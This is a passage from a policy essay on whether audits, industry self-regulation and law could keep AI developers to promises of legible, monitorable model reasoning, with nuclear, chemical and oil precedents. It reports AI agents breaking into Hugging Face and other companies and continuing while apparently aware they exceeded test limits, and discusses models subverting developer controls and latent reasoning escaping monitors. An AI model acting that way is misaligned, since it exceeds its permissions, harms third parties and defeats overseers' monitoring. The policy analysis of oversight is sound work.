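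The material on offer could still be very useful. OpenAI says that, depending on their task, assessors may receive material such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints matter because a fault can enter a model long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development and that tests of the finished model could not have caught them.

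The assessors examine different subjects, so what they could learn about legible reasoning varies. The judgments in this table are inferences from the published terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Could it see a change in architecture? | Could it see training that rewards reasoning text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against OpenAI unnoticed | Perhaps, and it should notice if reasoning became harder to read | Probably, from records of changes to training |
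| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Very likely, because its methods depend on how the layers connect | Only indirectly |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Perhaps, from the checkpoints | In that run only, and only if the records include what graders received |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unlikely | Unlikely, though it can read raw chains of thought |

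Apollo's project comes closest to checking legible reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already proposed building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to prove or disprove. This approach partly answers Cotra's objection that there is not yet enough to audit. The claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable is still loose, but an evaluator could disprove it by finding a counterexample.

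Goodfire is the assessor most likely to notice a new architecture, but it is also the least like an auditor. It specializes in interpretability, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a verifier has a potential conflict of interest when its client might buy it.

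OpenAI chose all four assessors. It must also approve the individual Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce will be on site for six weeks from early December. During that time it can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This gives OpenAI some reason to agree, because a published refusal to show what a grader received would make it look bad.

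Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this could be the most damaging restriction for legible reasoning. A developer would probably try a latent design on an internal model first. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it found that the model had stopped writing out its reasoning, it could not tell the public until OpenAI released the model. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee can put pressure on the company, but it is part of the OpenAI organization, and a rival would not learn from it whether OpenAI is holding back from latent designs.

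Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a grader had been reading chains of thought, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm that it had broken its own rule. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

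These terms are stronger than those of most corporate audits, which rarely let the auditor tell the public what the client withheld. But they are temporary. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. A promise about reasoning has to hold for every new model, and an assessor will not see changes that OpenAI makes after the assessment ends.

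### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House later listed under its parent company, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

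The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start. The text leaves room for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by December 31 each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting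 to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before writing the standards the auditor will check.

The accord does badly on all four tests. Each company chooses its own auditor and pays the fee, unless it finds one that works for free. The published terms give the auditor no specific right to see anything, and they provide for reports to the board committee but not to the public. A company could meet the deadline equally well by hiring a strict nonprofit and opening its training records or by hiring a consulting firm to review its procedures. This is close to TRUSTe's position, except that all six companies have signed, so people will have to tell the careful ones from the rest by the quality of their auditors.

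The accord doesn't mention architecture or reasoning text. If a company uses a chain-of-thought monitor, an auditor who must judge whether monitoring works should notice if it begins to fail. To find out whether a new design or a faulty grader caused the failure, the auditor would need the two kinds of record described above, and the company would decide whether to hand them over. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its part of the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, so auditors at these two companies may see much more than the accord requires. But the companies would be granting that extra access voluntarily, and they could narrow it without breaking the accord.

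### What the Gujarat rules would require of AI companies

The accord's six companies have all agreed to pay for or host an outside verifier, so they could adopt the Gujarat rules. They would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training. A body that none of them controls would assign evaluators at random and rotate them every year or two, before they became too familiar with the staff. A second team would repeat part of each evaluation, such as by drawing its own sample of 300 grader inputs or recalculating a model's opaque serial depth from its configuration.

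Random assignment would be the hardest part, because few organizations have the skill to evaluate developers. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and choosing at random among only four or five evaluators would not change much. Evaluators who moved from one developer to another would also know the first one's trade secrets, so companies would probably insist on long gaps between assignments, which would make the shortage worse. Re-checks are more practical because they need only a few people for a short time, and a company that already lets one team see its training records reveals little more by admitting another.

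Even honest verifiers with full access would not be enough to make a promise about architecture hold if the company could remove their central finding from the report. The finding would at least have to reach someone with the power to act on it. In Gujarat that was the regulator. At OpenAI it is a committee of the Foundation's board, and under the accord it is a committee of each company's own board, whose members are responsible for the company that would gain from the more efficient design.

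## Whether a shared reputation disciplines firms

A company's board may hesitate to act on bad news about a profitable design. The company's competitors have less reason to hesitate if they expect to share the blame for an accident. American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island because they expected to share the blame for another one. Oil companies had a similar reason to monitor one another after the Exxon Valdez spill, but they did much less.

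### How one firm's accident harms the rest

Outsiders often judge the firms in an industry alike. Lenox explains that a company's environmental record is hard to observe and harder to compare with other companies' records, so activists may attack a firm because it is large and visible, even if others are worse. A careful firm may gain little by publishing its own figures, and may even attract critics by giving them something to examine.

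Governments and investors do the same. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the American program for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not work out which companies had contributed to the dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee. In stock market research they cite, a recall by one drug company lowered the value of fifty rivals by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

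These losses give each firm a reason to care how the others behave, but they don't remove the temptation to free ride. A firm will take a precaution only if

cost of precaution < reduction in chance of accident × harm to that firm

Suppose an accident at any one of five equal firms would cost each of them $100 million. A $20 million precaution would lower one firm's risk by 10 percentage points. The precaution is worth $50 million to the industry but only $10 million to the firm that pays for it, so the firm doesn't take it. The other four would gain $40 million between them by making it act, but each would gain only $10 million and would rather leave the unpleasant policing to someone else.

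The problem shrinks when one firm is very large. A firm that would suffer $250 million of the harm gains $25 million from the same precaution, so it takes it without pressure. Nash observes that a few very large companies dominate chemicals, oil and forestry, three industries that wrote environmental codes. Such companies suffer much of the harm from their industry's bad reputation and can afford to develop a code.

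### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said the accident had made each utility "a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees took the title of the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from that remark. Rees found that each nuclear utility had operated in isolation before the accident. His book treats what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

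The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, describes how INPO worked around 2010. INPO had about 400 employees and a yearly budget of $99 million, which utilities funded according to how many reactors they owned. It matched the industry's salaries so that it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

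INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, usually with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest worked for other utilities and joined for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and three or four more preparing and writing its report.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

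The public never saw the grades. Secrecy makes sense for firms with a shared reputation, because publishing one plant's failures could hurt them all. But INPO shared its findings with two bodies that had power over the utilities. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could read the grades and charged lower premiums for sites that did well. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and might have lost its coverage. INPO also met four times a year with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

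### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and its criticism later led to several top executives losing their jobs. INPO claimed less credit for the closure in its own account. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the history in a January 1988 letter, which Austin (1988), an executive at the utility, forwarded to the NRC.

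INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and they told the chief executive. A year later they gave it the lowest grade, and Pate wrote that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". The managers became defensive. INPO sent another letter and another team, and Pate met privately with the company's two top executives. Senior NRC officials also complained to the company. In late 1986 the grade rose to 4.

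Around that time the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987. People interviewed afterward said that operators had played video games and had paper-ball fights in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone in the room was asleep.

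INPO's peer inspections found the decline at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but pressure from peers failed to fix it. A grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, according to the commission's chapter, but the plant received one and kept running for over a year.

After the shutdown, INPO pressed harder. It insisted on seeing the records of the company's internal investigation, which the company had at first refused to show. Pate's letter blamed senior management for the plant's culture and asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The closure cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine the NRC had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Other utilities could now see what might happen to a company that ignored INPO, although it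 was the NRC that had closed the plant.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors became safer by several measures. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. The chapter credits INPO with part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO and there were no nonmembers for comparison. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money.

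The NRC is the other obvious candidate for credit, but its critics thought it too weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collects their complaints. It quotes an NRC official who said in 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom shutdown, that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the official was right, INPO probably deserves more of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized INPO too, for inspecting some plants without enough rigor and for depending on the industry's money.

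INPO could detect a badly run plant and embarrass its owners, and most utilities seem to have responded. When one refused, INPO needed help from organizations that could cost the company money or close its plant.

### Chemical accidents and other firms' shares

If investors blame a whole industry for one firm's accident, the other firms' shares should fall, which gives a way to measure shared reputation. Barnett and King looked for this effect among 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for accidents that had killed or injured someone, and kept 92 after removing unclear cases and the Bhopal disaster, which was too extreme to include.

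For each share, they used about a year of past trading to estimate how it normally moved with the market. They then calculated its abnormal return for each day after an accident and added up the results over five days:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe the share's usual behavior. Suppose a share normally matches the market, so a is 0 and b is 1. If the market rises by 1 percent and the share falls by 0.1 percent, its abnormal return is −1.1 percent.

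| Period | Loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

In the middle period, a company worth $10 billion could expect to lose about $110 million because of an accident at another company's plant. Across all three periods, the firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average. Rivals must therefore have borne much of the total loss in the late 1980s, and firms are tempted to take too little care when others bear much of the loss from their accidents.

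The losses shrank after 1989 mainly because accidents at Responsible Care members did less damage to the rest of the industry. Members were no better protected than nonmembers from accidents at other firms. Membership therefore did not persuade investors that a firm was safer than its competitors, and the members' participation benefited every chemical firm, including those that had not joined.

Barnett and King think outreach may explain the effect. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association advertised heavily, and companies helped one another respond quickly when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said the visit had removed earlier fears, even though accidents would still happen. An accident may seem less like a sign of hidden danger across the industry if the public already knows that the plant can have accidents and has met the people who run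 it.

Only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the first figure in the table rests on very few accidents. Barnett and King did not measure how much outreach any firm did. They checked whether the memory of Bhopal had faded and found no sign that it had, but another change around 1990 could have produced the same pattern.

If they are right, a shared reputation made chemical firms work hard to reassure people. The program's early members did so without cutting pollution faster than other firms, though they may have had fewer serious accidents. AI companies could similarly calm the public by explaining how they monitor their models, while the models wrote down less and less of their reasoning.

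### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Nash reports that public opinion of the whole oil industry fell significantly. An executive at Amoco, a rival, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers". The next year the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, launched an environmental code.

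Exxon introduced a strict safety system for its employees and contractors worldwide, but the industry as a whole changed less. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how the Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while also serving as the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The federal regulator adopted many of these weak standards as its own rules.

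For years the Petroleum Institute also resisted a rule that would require every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system, though many of the companies already used such systems in the North Sea and Canada. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Reputation can hardly explain the difference, since many of the same companies operated in both under the same names. The commission attributes it to different safety cultures and regulation.

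In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The accident also hurt other companies. The government temporarily stopped deepwater drilling, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by as much as 50 percent, according to early reports.

Drilling companies had nothing like INPO's inspections or grades. The commission points out that such a system would be harder to run for them because they use varied technology and many contractors. The companies also worried about revealing secrets to competitors and breaking antitrust law. But nuclear utilities had also been fragmented until the Three Mile Island accident frightened them into working together.

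Fear of shared blame also fades when years pass without a major accident. The Gulf of Mexico had gone without a major spill since 1979, although operators reported 79 losses of well control there between 1996 and 2009. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the oil industry promised to pay for research on cleaning up spills, but the commission found that the industry soon forgot its promise. INPO's regular inspections and annual meeting gave nuclear executives a reason to keep thinking about safety in years when nothing went wrong.

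### Whether AI companies share a reputation

American utilities mostly did not compete for customers. If a neighbor's reactor closed, a utility gained little business, so it could lend the neighbor an expert without helping a competitor. AI companies do compete, and this can reverse the incentive. Suppose an incident at one AI developer costs it and a second developer $300 million of business each. If no customers switch between them, the second developer loses $300 million and has good reason to help prevent the incident. If another $500 million of business moves from the first developer to the second, the second ends up $200 million ahead.

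Competition does not always have this effect. Airlines compete for passengers, but they know that a crash on one airline makes people afraid to fly on any. In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, so Boeing had a strong incentive to make flying safer. The oil spill commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five by 1991, even though airlines operated at least ten times as many flights. Airlines also had a federal regulator and could not hide a crash. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggests in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the AI industry should define success as airlines do, by punctual service without accidents.

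The agent incidents of summer 2026 harmed AI companies both individually and as a group. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, restricted internal use of it and slowed the company's research. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to investigate and discover that its own models had also broken into outside companies, and Meta then made a similar discovery. This is some evidence of discipline, since one company's accident led two rivals to check their own systems.

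Members of Congress responded to several companies at once. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. All three companies had had incidents of their own, so his request does not show that anyone blamed an innocent company. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to shared punishment because it would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, whether or not they had caused an incident.

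By September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all saying that AI development should slow down. ABC News reports that Sam Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and it lists competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Nuclear utilities founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. By December 2026 AI companies had admitted outside evaluators, but none had announced that it would let a rival's engineers inspect its training.

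Researchers cannot use share prices to measure how much of the damage was shared, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded stock that summer. Anthropic has been preparing since June to sell shares to the public. If it does, researchers could repeat Barnett and King's test to see whether a later accident at OpenAI lowers or raises Anthropic's share price.

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Such a brand is an attempt to have a reputation separate from the rest of the industry's, and it helps the company most when a competitor gets into trouble. It also makes the company's own failures more damaging, because they contradict what it is selling.

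In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. As in the dispute over Astra, critics blamed one company for a specific decision. This is mildly encouraging for promises about legible reasoning, since weakening a safety promise hurt the company's reputation. But a competitor that had never promised to pause couldn't be criticized for dropping that promise. If critics mainly punish companies for falling short of their own promises, the safest course for a company is to promise less.

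AI companies therefore seem to share a political reputation more than a commercial one. Congress may regulate all of them because of what one did, while critics and customers can still tell them apart. That gives each company some reason to want its rivals to avoid a disaster, but much less reason to help them than the utilities had.

### Whether customers would notice the loss

Chemical makers mostly sell to other manufacturers, and Nash argues that this is partly why the public doesn't distinguish between them and sees their risks more clearly than their benefits. Drug makers sell products whose benefits people feel, and the public regards them more favorably, although a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to side effects. AI companies resemble drug makers in that their customers know the products by name and judge them by whether they work.

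A model that had stopped writing out its reasoning could work just as well, and customers might prefer it if it were faster or cheaper. Many of them were worried about price in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which said AI had reduced their costs by less than 10 percent. Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". This is only indirect evidence about legibility, but it suggests that many business customers would welcome a design that did the same work for less money.

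Most customers could not see a decline in legibility for themselves, because OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from users. They would have to learn of it from a technical document like Astra's system card. Specialist buyers might read one. A bank that lets AI agents move money, for example, has reason to ask whether anyone could reconstruct what an agent did and why.

An accident would not necessarily expose the loss of legible reasoning either, since giving it up is more like removing a flight recorder than having a crash. In the Hugging Face case, thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and kept coordinating after they had found the answers they wanted. The Center for AI Safety adds that some agents' recorded reasoning suggests they recognized that they were exceeding the limits of the test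 and continued, which makes the incident look considerably worse for OpenAI.

If the agents had reasoned without text, Hugging Face would still have known about the break-in, but OpenAI might have been able to describe it as a malfunction. A company that gives up legible reasoning could therefore protect its reputation after an accident, unless outsiders treat the missing record as a fault. Nuclear utilities had an insurer that could similarly demand proof of good oversight before anything had gone wrong. An insurer of AI agents could charge a developer more when its models became harder to monitor, but it would first need reliable measurements and developers that could not easily do without its coverage.

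## Whether self-regulation needs the threat of law

A legislature can demand proof of good oversight from every firm, while an insurer can demand it only from firms that need its coverage. Even the prospect of a law may be enough to change what firms do. But a firm may restrain itself just enough to make politicians lose interest, or may only appear to restrain itself.

### Doing enough to prevent a law

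Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model the threat of law in three steps. First, firms decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Next, the public decides whether to mount a political campaign. Finally, if it does, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a rule. Firms can prevent the campaign by cleaning up until the remaining improvement is worth less to the public than the time, money and expertise the campaign would take.

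Suppose ten plants pollute a valley. A filter on any one of them would be worth $10 million to the neighbors, and a campaign costing them $25 million would win a law requiring filters on all ten. If the industry voluntarily fits seven filters, the remaining three would be worth $30 million to the neighbors, so they campaign. If it fits eight, the remaining two would be worth only $20 million, so they don't.

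| Outcome | Working filters | Value to neighbors | Cost of campaign | Neighbors' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors campaign and win a law | 10 | $100 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Industry fits eight filters | 8 | $80 million | None | $80 million |
| Industry claims eight, but half don't work | 4 | $40 million | None | $40 million |

In the second row everyone is better off than under the law. The neighbors save the cost of a campaign, and the industry saves the cost of two filters and its own lobbying. But the voluntary program has prevented a stricter rule, and two plants keep polluting. In the third row the neighbors lose badly because they can't tell that half the filters are useless.

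Thomas Lyon, one of the model's creators, interprets it hopefully in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). He writes that if voluntary action turns out to be inadequate, citizens can still campaign later with the resources they saved. That holds for filters, which a plant can add in any year. It is less reassuring for AI architecture, because once the leading developers have rebuilt their models around latent reasoning, a law forcing them to switch back would cost them much more than one that kept them from starting.

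Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the theory with data on toxic releases in American states, using membership in conservation groups to measure how easily the public could organize. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the theory predicts. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threat of law, because such states may also have plant managers who care about pollution, or newspapers that embarrass polluters.

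Lyon's own example of an industry heading off regulation is Responsible Care, which a former president of the chemical association called "the industry's franchise to operate". Given its members' pollution record and how little outsiders could check, the early program seems to fit the third row better than the second.

A single firm may restrain itself for the opposite reason, to bring about a law. Lyon describes how DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, volunteered in 1988 to stop producing them by 1999. At the time, an international treaty required only a 50 percent cut. DuPont's decision showed governments that a complete phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 they amended the treaty to require one. DuPont was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes, so it gained the most from the stricter rule.

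An AI developer that had learned to keep a powerful model's reasoning legible at little cost would have a commercial reason to support a law requiring legibility. Its own models would be the best evidence that other developers could comply. Its promise to keep reasoning legible would last as long as it stayed ahead of competitors in doing so.

Lyon is less impressed by voluntary programs that governments sponsor. In the United States, he writes, they tend to appear when politicians can't pass anything stronger. After President Clinton's energy tax failed in 1993, voluntary climate programs replaced it. The prospect of such a program can even encourage an industry to fight harder against a law, because the industry expects something milder if the law fails. The White House accord of September 2026 came after a stronger plan stalled inside the administration, so it is weak evidence that a law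 is close.

### Promises made under inspection

A threat may get a firm to make a promise but not to keep it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency program that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

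Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

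The first two findings seem to conflict because they concern different moments. A firm that signs up to escape an immediate threat gets what it wanted as soon as it signs. Regular inspection continues after that, and it also assures the firm that its competitors aren't cheating. These conditions weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the plants may explain part of the result. Inspection also has to carry consequences, as the extra inspections in Gujarat showed.

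This suggests that a law giving an agency the right to inspect AI companies could make their voluntary promises of legible reasoning more reliable, even if the law set no requirements for how models reason. Brief political pressure that ended once companies had publicly signed their promises would do much less.

### How American stockbrokers regulate themselves

In some industries, government does more than threaten to regulate; it lets a private body write and enforce the rules, and supervises that body. The leading American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. As Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses the people who sell securities.

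FINRA differs from the early Responsible Care program in three ways. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker can't escape the rules by leaving. FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or bar it from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

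Compulsory membership addresses both free riding and adverse selection, because careless firms have to join and can't choose an easier program. It also makes expulsion a severe punishment, since an expelled broker can no longer do business. Because this gives a private body so much power, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

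Government supervision doesn't guarantee that the private body will be strict. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, though he ran it through a part of the business that they said was outside their authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that although FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, critics worry that the public governors' interests can shift over time.

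A voluntary program can turn into this kind of body, as one did in the electric industry. From 1968 an industry council wrote standards for keeping the North American grid running, and utilities followed them by choice. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Two years later Congress made the standards compulsory, and the council's successor now enforces them with large fines, overseen by a federal regulator. The industry already had standards and engineers who understood them, so Congress mainly had to add the penalties.

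AI has no equivalent statute. The SEC and the federal regulators of electricity and futures trading all have explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, although Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency that does. None of their statutes covers how companies build AI models, so Congress would have to pass a new one.

### What the EU asks developers to report

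European law comes closest to covering legible reasoning directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to do so. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act. A company that doesn't sign the code must show another way that it complies.

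Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report must describe the model's architecture in general terms and explain how it differs from the company's earlier models. It must also cover developments that change the wider picture of risk. The code gives two examples that closely fit the dispute over Astra: a new architecture that makes models much more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

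The company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. A developer whose safety case depends on reading the chain of thought should therefore say so, and should update the report if the reasoning becomes unreadable. The company must also outline the techniques it expects to use to develop the model over the next six months, which could give the AI Office early warning of a move to latent reasoning.

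The AI Office receives all this unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. It can also ask for a detailed description of the architecture. METR, by contrast, may learn about Anthropic's architecture but can't necessarily tell anyone. The code also requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to chains of thought, where these exist. It normally limits any delay in publishing the evaluators' findings to 30 business days.

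Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had power to act on what it reads. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. If hiding a new design were worth €500 million to that company, the fine would deter it only when the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above about 42 percent.

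But the code doesn't oblige anyone to keep reasoning legible. It lists transparency into the chain of thought as one possible safeguard among many. A company could adopt latent reasoning, report the change honestly and argue that other safeguards made up for it. The Commission would then have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable before it could restrict the model. The main report is also due only when a model goes on the market, so a design used internally might go unnoticed for some time. Meta, whose researchers developed one of the best-known latent designs, announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code.

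### American bills and state laws

No US federal law requires developers to keep reasoning legible or to report when legibility declines. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised in November, is most closely connected to the promises companies have already made. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September OpenAI backed a version that would require developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

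The other two bills would give government more direct control. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Developers would then have a new reason to keep their agents' reasoning readable, because they would have to pay for harm that a monitor could have prevented.

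The central provisions of all three concern dangerous models in general, not how a model reasons. A regulator with the power to evaluate models or approve releases could test monitorability, but a later regulator could drop the test.

Unlike federal law, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The statute doesn't mention chains of thought, but if OpenAI wrote a numerical limit on the loss of monitoring into its framework, crossing that limit would break California law.

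The company could avoid that by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a broken promise more public and more embarrassing, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial compared with the value of a better architecture.

State laws also do not protect the evidence that legible reasoning provides. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they require developers to report safety incidents, but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep particular evidence. A developer whose agent broke into another company would have to report the break-in, but would not have to keep a readable record of what the agent had been planning. California may go further. Hashim and colleagues report that in November it unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent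 monitors inside AI companies.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company's public promise can have legal force even if no law required the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. It used this power against TRUSTe, the seller of privacy seals.

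Suppose a developer tells business customers that it never rewards or punishes its models' reasoning during training, but a faulty grader does so anyway. The statement is false, even if nobody at the company knew. A bank that chose the model because it wanted an accurate record of what its agents were doing could say the statement influenced its decision. The FTC could demand the training records, which outside evaluators can see only with the company's permission.

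The statements OpenAI has actually made would be harder to use. Pachocki wrote that the company had "strived" to keep its rule, and the accidental grading doesn't make that claim about effort false. OpenAI put no number on its limit for the loss of monitoring, so nobody could prove a breach. A case would also need customers who cared, and many people who use a chatbot have never heard of a chain of thought.

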